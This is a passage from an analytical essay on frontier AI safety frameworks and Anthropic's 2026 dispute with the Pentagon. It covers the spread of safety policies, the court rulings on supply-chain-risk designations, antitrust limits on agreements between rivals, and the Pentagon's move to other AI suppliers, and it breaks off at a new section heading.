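Amodei placed the models of 2023 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it gave real practical help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then need security good enough to stop criminals or terrorists from stealing the model. The released version would also have to withhold the dangerous information even when experts tried to extract it. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it had a level 3 model.

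OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own policy, it counted both as successes and wrote that the two companies had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, though Google DeepMind took about eight months. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research group GovAI.

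Governments took up the idea as well. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

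The companies copied the basic structure of testing for dangerous abilities and matching the safeguards to the results. Some also copied Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic began using its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and wrote that some other companies now have similar classifiers for biological weapons.

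Developers were slower to copy measures that let outsiders check them. The signatories in Seoul had no shared thresholds and postponed discussing them until a later summit in France. In November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. If only twelve companies had a framework in early 2026, at least four of the sixteen original signatories had not published one.

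Rivals also did not copy a limit that cost Anthropic a lot of money. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. If the race to the top worked equally well for every kind of restraint, at least one American competitor should have done the same. The practices that spread were mostly ones a company could adopt without losing customers.

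### Influence or outside pressure

Anthropic came first, but that doesn't prove the others followed its example. In his speech, Amodei credited the idea of responsible scaling policies to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have taken it from there too. All three companies also faced the same governments. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to write such documents. Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that some of the similarity may be parallel development by large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure.

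However, Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which suggests that a common cause was not the only factor. The most likely explanation is that companies used Anthropic's framework as a template to meet a deadline set by the summits. Internal records from OpenAI or Google would help settle whether this is right, as would a case in which rivals adopted a burdensome practice that no government was asking for.

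The two explanations lead to different advice. If Anthropic's example was decisive, a single company can improve an industry by acting first. If the summits were decisive, the companies might have written similar documents without Anthropic, and its restraint added less than its leaders believe.

Copying can also spread weaker standards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to loosen their own commitments. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Anthropic sometimes follows other companies too.

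### What Anthropic stood to lose in 2026

The dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test of the commercial argument, because this time restraint had an obvious financial cost. A day after suing, Anthropic told a judge in San Francisco that its lost revenue that year could reach billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in court filings that Pentagon work accounted for hundreds of millions of dollars of expected 2026 revenue, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The larger figure, "multiple billions", covered the whole business, including the possible loss of customers who read Hegseth's ban in the broadest way and stopped dealing with Anthropic altogether. Rao warned that the damage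 would be "almost impossible to reverse" if the government's actions stood.

Anthropic had a reason to choose a high estimate, since it was asking for an urgent court order and had to show that waiting would seriously harm it. But the fear was reasonable, because switching to another chatbot would hurt a defence contractor much less than losing its military business.

Most large private customers seem to have stayed, at least at first. On 17 March, Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) reported that major partners and corporate customers were not changing their contracts. The confirmed departures were mainly government agencies acting on the president's order. However, Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* included a gloomier assessment that businesses had put "pencils down" on Anthropic projects because of the designation. Both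 may be true, since a customer can keep an existing contract while putting off a new one, and few contracts come up for renewal within two weeks.

Rao's forecast was also never fully tested. It described what would happen if the government's actions remained in force, but Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, according to Lawfare's coverage of a later hearing. Without the injunction, nervous customers might have behaved differently.

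### The movement between ChatGPT and Claude

Consumers reacted within hours. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile app use. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, almost four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as on the day before. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 per cent. American downloads of Claude rose by 37 per cent on Friday and another 51 per cent on Saturday, when Claude became the top app in Apple's US store. By Monday it was the most downloaded app across all phones in the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

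eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the backlash by writing that "we shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He also said he planned to amend the contract to bar the government from using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. This was the closest the dispute came to a race to the top, because customers punished a company for appearing less careful than its rival, and within days it was promising a limit on the same subject. How much the promise would restrict the government depended on how the contract would define surveillance.

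The percentages make the shift look larger than it was. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users rose by 10 per cent worldwide and ChatGPT's by 3 per cent. But Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many daily users that day as Claude. In the United States, ChatGPT's daily users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but some of this may have been an ordinary weekend dip, since Lee puts them only 2 per cent below the previous week.

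Claude was already climbing the rankings in Apple's store before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. It ranked 124th on 28 January and had risen about 100 places by 22 February. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by adding a feature that imports a user's saved information from other chatbots. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose by 9 per cent over the same weekend, compared with a usual daily increase of 2 per cent, although Google had no part in the dispute. So the refusal probably caused much of the sudden jump, but not the whole climb. Lee's figures stop on 3 March, too early to show how many of the new users stayed.

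### Why growth after the refusal proves little

Anthropic's total sales grew very quickly in the same months. The company usually reports a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. It reported a run rate of $14 billion on 12 February, two weeks before the refusal, over $30 billion on 6 April, and over $47 billion in May. The run rate more than tripled during a period in which the government tried to cut the company off from much of its market.

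This shows that refusing the Pentagon didn't ruin Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the refusal helped. The company was already growing fast, and said in February that its run rate had risen more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At tenfold a year, a run rate of $14 billion on 12 February would have reached nearly $20 billion by 6 April even without the dispute.

The actual figure was at least $10 billion higher, so growth did speed up. The obvious alternative explanation is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Barbara Booth, in an article republished by LightSource, wrote that the dispute had helped the brand with consumers, but that Claude Code was one of the company's fastest-growing products and brought in billions of dollars a year from developers and large companies. Spending by programmers who chose it because it wrote good code would have counted towards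 the run rate regardless of what Amodei had told Hegseth. Phone subscriptions from an audience one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's could hardly account for an extra $10 billion.

The totals also combine two effects that began within a day of each other. The refusal may have attracted customers while the government's penalties drove others away. A run rate shows only the net result, so even flat sales could have hidden a large gain and an equal loss.

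To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare customers who differed only in their connection to the dispute. To measure the effect of the penalties, they could compare private companies that held defence contracts with similar companies that did not. If Claude's sales grew over two months by 40 per cent among the contractors and 60 per cent among the other companies, the penalties would have reduced growth among contractors by about 20 percentage points, because improvements to Claude would have affected both groups.

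The gain in reputation is harder to measure, since almost every American customer could have read about the refusal. One could compare Claude's growth in the United States with its growth in countries where the same products were on sale but the dispute got little attention. The refusal probably helped if growth sped up more in the United States, while an equal speedup in both would probably be due to the product. The comparison would require data from several countries and several months of earlier sales, because American demand might have risen faster for some other reason.

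### Whether a weaker company could do the same

Critics can accept that Anthropic came through the dispute well and still deny that other companies could do the same. A fast-growing company can more easily afford to refuse a contract than a struggling one. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. Even if the government had spent all of that in one year, it would have been about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue run rate in February, but half the revenue of a company with annual sales of $400 million.

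Fast growth also makes it easier to recover from a penalty. Suppose the designation had cost Anthropic $3 billion a year in sales, which is one reading of "multiple billions". A company with a run rate of $14 billion that was growing tenfold a year would replace that in about a month. At 20 per cent a year, it would take about 13 months.

The criticism is fair, but it makes the decision look safer than it was at the time. On 26 February, Amodei knew about Hegseth's threat, but not that Claude would top the app charts or that a court would step in. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, but it was much less certain that it could afford the punishment, since a loss of $3 billion would have been about a fifth of the run rate.

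*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that Anthropic's governance is unlikely to hold under real pressure and that staff should treat the company as a normal frontier laboratory. That February, Anthropic kept its two limits on military use, but two days before it refused Hegseth's terms, it gave up its promise to pause, partly because it feared falling behind its competitors.

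Dubach objects on different grounds, arguing that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. But it seems at least as likely that they have more reason, since companies often imitate whoever is taking their customers, and Altman promised his amendment just as people were deleting ChatGPT.

A small developer with no military customers would lose almost nothing by promising never to help with mass surveillance, but its promise would put little pressure on anyone else. Amodei's argument depends on companies that are strong enough for others to notice and secure enough to turn money down. It also depends on weaker rivals following them, although those rivals would often gain the most from taking the contracts that the stronger companies refuse.

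## The case that limits should be set by governments or by agreement

A company that refuses a contract out of restraint loses the revenue, while its rivals may profit. The Pentagon and the people who want binding rules for AI agree that a single supplier should not be in that position. The Pentagon concludes that the elected government should decide how the military uses a model, within the law, and that suppliers should have no say. Reformers instead want a statute or joint agreement that sets limits for every competitor, so that no company loses a contract by keeping them.

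### The Pentagon's view

Besides its argument about democratic authority, the Pentagon has a practical reason to reject suppliers' limits. A military that buys models from four companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, has to know which list applies to which system. The lists may also change when a contract comes up for renewal or a company gets a new owner. Statutes can also change, but voters can remove the legislators who write them.

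According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Those were the two uses Anthropic forbade, so if his statement was true, accepting the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. Its refusal suggests that it objected on principle, or wanted to be free to change its mind.

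Emil Michael has since described the dispute more broadly, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic did allow the military to use Claude for weapons development, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) noted in its report on the appeals court's ruling.

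### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, as Congress required. Judge Rita Lin heard the case about 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the 2010 law, together with the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements.

The Pentagon's lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic had become untrustworthy by trying to restrict the military's use of Claude, and that its public criticism was not the reason for the designation. They added that the company could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that Anthropic could get only by showing that it was likely to win its case. She called the designation "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". "Arbitrary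 and capricious" is a legal term for a decision without a reasoned basis in the evidence.

The injunction did not make the Pentagon a customer again. Lin (2026) wrote that the department could still move to other AI providers if it followed the ordinary rules. The government appealed on 2 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She decided the case on the written record, without a trial, and found for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her reading of the statute depended on the word "adversary" in Section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic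 had told the department openly what it would not allow, and the two sides had argued about it for months in polite emails. Lin found that the government had never explained the "inferential leap" from that disagreement to a fear that the company would poison its own models, according to Mondaq.

The department had also skipped steps the law requires. The secretary may use § 3252 only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government admitted procedural errors. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no power to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

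The First Amendment claim required Anthropic to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties. The government could then try to show that it would have acted the same way without them. Michael's memorandum made this hard, because it listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the things that had raised the risk. The department also weakened its case by continuing to negotiate after the designation. From April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Lin thought that a government that truly feared sabotage would not have continued negotiating or discussed working together on Mythos.

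She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the penalties took effect. The risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how deployed models work, which the company could have "readily dispelled".

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling therefore leaves most of the Pentagon's argument about authority intact. The department can insist on "all lawful uses" and buy from someone else, but it can't punish a supplier for publicly disagreeing.

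### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

The other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, three of its judges refused to suspend the designation during the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

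At the hearing in May, two of the judges seemed to think the nature of the technology was reason enough for concern. Gregory Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks could apply to any supplier's model. On 25 September the two judges ruled for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

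The 2018 act refers to "any person" where § 3252 refers to "an adversary". The act covers the risk that such a person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words before it, which describe hostile acts. The majority instead used dictionary meanings, under which to "manipulate" something is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" is to decline to allow. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives a critical account of this reasoning. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

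Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the act covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's reasons.

The court still had to decide whether the risk was serious enough to justify exclusion. It deferred considerably to the department on national security and relied on two episodes: the refusal of government users' prompts in 2025, and the disagreement over a military operation abroad, which media reports in the record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

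These episodes are weak evidence for that fear, since Anthropic had fixed the refusals and told the department it did not object to the operation. But the majority's worry doesn't depend entirely on them. A company that can train a model to refuse some tasks could train the next version to refuse more, perhaps in ways that testing misses, and if the model refused during a battle, a remedy afterward would come too late for the commander.

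The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, but found that the department acted against the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its speech. It also held that the department had met due process by promptly explaining its decision and then giving the company a fair chance to contest it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

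Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of the 2018 act. She read the list of verbs as Anthropic did and found support in the history of the law, which Congress had passed to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She also objected that the majority's definition turns an ordinary disagreement about terms into a matter of national security, because a contractor poses a supply chain risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. A contractor would then have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

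Her reading seems more natural. "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" sounds like a list of attacks, and few people would say a carmaker manipulates a car by fitting an advertised speed limiter. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "adversary" from the older law.

### Why both rulings can stand

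Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that the older law, § 3252, requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. The majority reads the newer law as requiring no bad motive, so conduct that does not meet § 3252's test can still meet the newer law's.

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains the different results on the statutes, but it has nothing to do with the courts' disagreement about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to a refused contract term. Both rulings remain in force because they concern different government actions, and neither court has to follow the other.

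The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business because Hegseth's wider ban is no longer in effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that whether the exclusion covers a contractor's administrative work will depend on the case. Steptoe pointed out in October that the department had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it would need to do to apply the exclusion broadly.

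On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that he denied the company the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

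On 18 November the government opposed the request for a rehearing by the full court, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases. But two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

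### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

The September ruling also matters to Anthropic's competitors. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so by the majority's definition all of them manipulate their products. The secretary would still have to show that excluding a particular company was reasonable, but a court that defers to him on national security will seldom disagree. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether supply chain risks now include a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying.

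The two rulings together reduce P, the penalty for refusing in the contract inequality, but do not remove it. After Lin's decision, a company that keeps a limit need not fear losing every private customer that also sells to the military. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it can lose its own contract and the defence work it does through other contractors. A developer could bear that loss if it gets most of its revenue elsewhere, but not if it sells mainly to the military.

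The majority's emphasis on training also has the odd effect of making a purely contractual restriction look safer for a supplier than one it has built into the model, because a contract clause can't make a weapon fail. But a customer can ignore the clause without the supplier finding out.

### Limits set by statute

Reformers would take the decision about which uses to refuse away from suppliers. If a law forbids a use, no competitor can legally supply it, so q, the chance that a rival replaces a company that refuses, falls close to zero. The cautious company also keeps the contract, because it can offer everything the law allows on the same terms as its rivals. Companies that would all prefer to refuse no longer need to guess whether the others will.

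Such a law would work best if it restricted the government as a buyer. If Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI to analyse Americans' location records in bulk without a warrant, every contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude that use once the law took effect, without renegotiation. The law would also satisfy the Pentagon's stated principle, since elected representatives would have made the decision, so the two views conflict only until Congress acts.

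Before the dispute, Congress had mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. It usually legislates on such matters through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy and authorises spending. The act for the 2024 fiscal year required the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The following year's act required regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can object to what is reported, but the reports do not stop the Pentagon from fielding a weapon.

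A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to write. A law against any weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human would forbid the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which detects and shoots down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. If the law exempted all defensive weapons, the Pentagon could describe many weapons as defensive. Legislators would have to specify which targets, places and lengths of time are acceptable, and what a human must know before approving an attack.

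On surveillance, Congress came closer to a firm limit. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. The bill would have closed much of the gap that Amodei later described, which lets agencies buy data they could not seize. Anthropic's restriction was broader, because the bill covered how agencies acquire data but not what a model may do with data the government already holds.

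### Agreements between rivals

Companies could also try to bind each other without waiting for Congress. But in antitrust cases, US courts are suspicious of rivals who agree on their terms of sale, whatever their motives. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts consider some agreements, such as price fixing, illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

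If Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed not to sell to the Pentagon without a ban on mass surveillance, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that other vendors were available. Removing those alternatives would be the purpose of the agreement, but it would also make the agreement legally vulnerable, because antitrust law exists to give customers such alternatives.

The closest precedent involves another group that refused to work for a government. In 1983 about a hundred Washington lawyers who defended poor people accused of crimes stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal in itself, even if better pay would have improved the defence of the poor. The AI companies would have a better case because they would not be asking for money, and a court would probably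 apply the rule of reason.

AI developers that agree among themselves to limits could still lose an antitrust case. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason and ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, even though the dentists said they were protecting patients. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. People who warn of a race to the bottom in AI are making a very similar argument.

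An agreement on the pace of development would face the same objection, because it would delay new products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by promising to stop. Unlike the carmakers' delay, a pause in AI training would be meant to make the public safer, but after the engineers' case companies could not rely on that difference alone. They would need to show that the agreement helped competition, for instance by giving customers products they could trust, and that a narrower agreement would not have achieved the same benefit.

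Narrower agreements are easier to defend. Developers can share safety research or agree on a common test for dangerous capabilities, and each can then decide how to respond to the results. A joint minimum standard for safeguards is riskier but may be defensible if the process is open and is not used to exclude a competitor. An agreement not to release models before a set date is riskier still.

Developers can coordinate in some ways without an agreement. Each can refuse a use on its own and publish its terms, which others can copy. Rivals can also lobby together, since the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that antitrust law does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation. The four companies could therefore jointly ask Congress to ban a use, but agreeing to refuse it in the meantime would carry antitrust risk.

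Government approval would remove much of the antitrust risk. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer does not stop a private party from suing. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, goes further by giving companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Both routes require the cooperation of an administration that was the customer on the other side of this dispute. The government could also sue, because federal law lets the United States claim triple damages when an antitrust violation raises its costs.

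Even a lawful arrangement may attract scrutiny from a government that dislikes its purpose. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to stricter emissions limits than the first Trump administration wanted. It closed the investigation a few months later without taking action, but other companies had seen that cooperation could lead to an investigation.

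### Objections to binding rules

Laws change slowly. Congress wrote the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 with wiretaps in mind. But an AI developer can revise its usage policy within weeks of discovering a new ability in its model. Congress could reduce the problem by forbidding an outcome, such as profiling people in bulk without a warrant, and leaving the technology undefined. However, broad wording gives officials more room to interpret the law, and the interpretations may be secret.

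A more serious difficulty is that the government writing the law may want the use that the law would forbid. A supplier's restriction helps citizens mainly in that situation, since a government that doesn't want to watch them doesn't need a contract clause to stop it. Enforcement is doubtful for the same reason. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the people who sued could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Victims of secret AI surveillance would have the same trouble. Anthropic could not help them either, because it cannot see what the military asks Claude to do.

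A statute and a supplier's own limits can therefore check each other, because a supplier can refuse work that a bad law allows, and a good law binds suppliers that would not refuse. This works only if the law lets suppliers set stricter terms without being punished. The D.C. Circuit is now considering whether it does. Someone who accepts the Pentagon's argument about democratic authority will see the supplier's power to refuse as the problem, since it lets an unelected company overrule a decision that voters could reverse.

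American law also doesn't bind foreign rivals, but of the two uses in dispute, this matters mainly for autonomous weapons. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans, no Chinese company would take over the Pentagon's contract, and the United States would give up no advantage on the battlefield. But an opponent that fields autonomous weapons may react faster than an army that waits for human approval. The usual remedy is a treaty, and governments have discussed these weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons since 2014. Its members decide by consensus, so any state that expects to benefit from autonomous weapons can block a ban.

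The objection is strongest against laws or agreements that slow development. If all American developers pause together, none of them falls behind another, but Chinese companies can use the time to catch up. They would do so in every market where the two countries' models compete, regardless of what the Pentagon buys.

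## Whether rivals supply what one company refuses

After Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, rivals took over within about seven months the work Claude had been doing for the Pentagon, such as sorting intelligence. Nobody outside the government can say whether any of them now provides models for the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, because the military does not publish what it asks the models to do. The best available evidence is what the new contracts allow.

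### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 27 February Altman publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm, then a few hours later announced OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, the first new agreement. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

The military still had no working replacement for Claude after the signature. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in the war. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the ban, the military was not yet using models from Google, OpenAI or xAI on classified systems.

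Google signed an agreement for classified work in the last week of April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Some reports count seven companies and others eight because Oracle joined later the same day, according to a Breaking Defense update. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, noted that Anthropic was not included.

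Among the eight suppliers, the realistic replacements for Claude were still the three companies that had won awards alongside Anthropic in July 2025. Of the others, Nvidia mainly designs chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly rent out computing power.

By May the Pentagon reportedly needed less than three months to bring a new supplier onto its classified networks, down from 18 months or more. Faster access makes any supplier easier to replace, but the staff who use the model still have to test the new one and rebuild their tools around it. In June the department was still testing the three rivals' models as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

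Even willing suppliers took months to reach ordinary users. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, it offered only Google's Gemini and promised to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both have clearance for sensitive but unclassified work, such as planning and logistics. The dispute had kept Claude off the platform.

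Hegseth had given the department six months, until late August, to stop using Claude, but it missed the deadline. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 5 October a defence official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter said the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. If both accounts are right, the department stopped within a few days of Michael's target and about five weeks after Hegseth's deadline.

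There are two reasons to be careful about that date. First, Michael had said in September that all the work on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago", which is hard to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who described Claude as part of Maven and still in wide use. Second, when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, his answer, reproduced by Freedom Bunker, was narrower than the October statement: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That leaves room for other uses, possibly including defensive cybersecurity with Mythos, which he had described in May as a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

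### Whether the replacements were as good

The Pentagon called Claude a danger to national security and then relied on it for months in a war. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Former officials and contractors told the BBC that staff saw Claude as critical for sorting large amounts of information. One former senior official remembered "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools when Hegseth first gave the order.

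The delay doesn't prove that Claude was the better model, since engineers would have had a similar problem replacing Gemini if Palantir had started with that. Palantir had built Claude into Maven, so engineers had to take it out and connect something else without interrupting the work of people fighting a war. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former defence official, said the slow removal showed that these systems are "not just plug and play".

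A company that refuses a customer's request keeps its bargaining power for as long as it stays ahead if its model is much better than its rivals', but if it is merely hard to remove, that power lasts only until the customer has removed it.

Michael claimed that the change was an improvement, saying that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". But Michael had led the negotiations against Anthropic, so he was unlikely to say that the replacements were worse. The Pentagon has not published a test of the models on military tasks that would support his claim. The BBC's sources said that some military departments had begun using OpenAI's tools more widely, but staff who are losing Claude would do that whether or not they preferred ChatGPT.

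Another official told Vincent that, using a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is weaker evidence for the other side than it sounds, because the official blamed the government's systems rather than the models on them. GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, so Claude would have been slow there too.

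The military probably lost time and some convenience during the changeover, but there is little sign of a lasting loss. It now also depends less on any one company. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever it thought of Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. With several suppliers already connected, the department could replace the next company that refuses much faster than it replaced Anthropic.

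When Hegseth told Amodei in February about the other vendors, he was partly describing alternatives the Pentagon did not have ready. Rivals were willing to sign, but their models were not yet working where the Pentagon needed them. For Anthropic's bargaining position alone, February was a much better time to refuse than October would have been.

### What the new contracts allow

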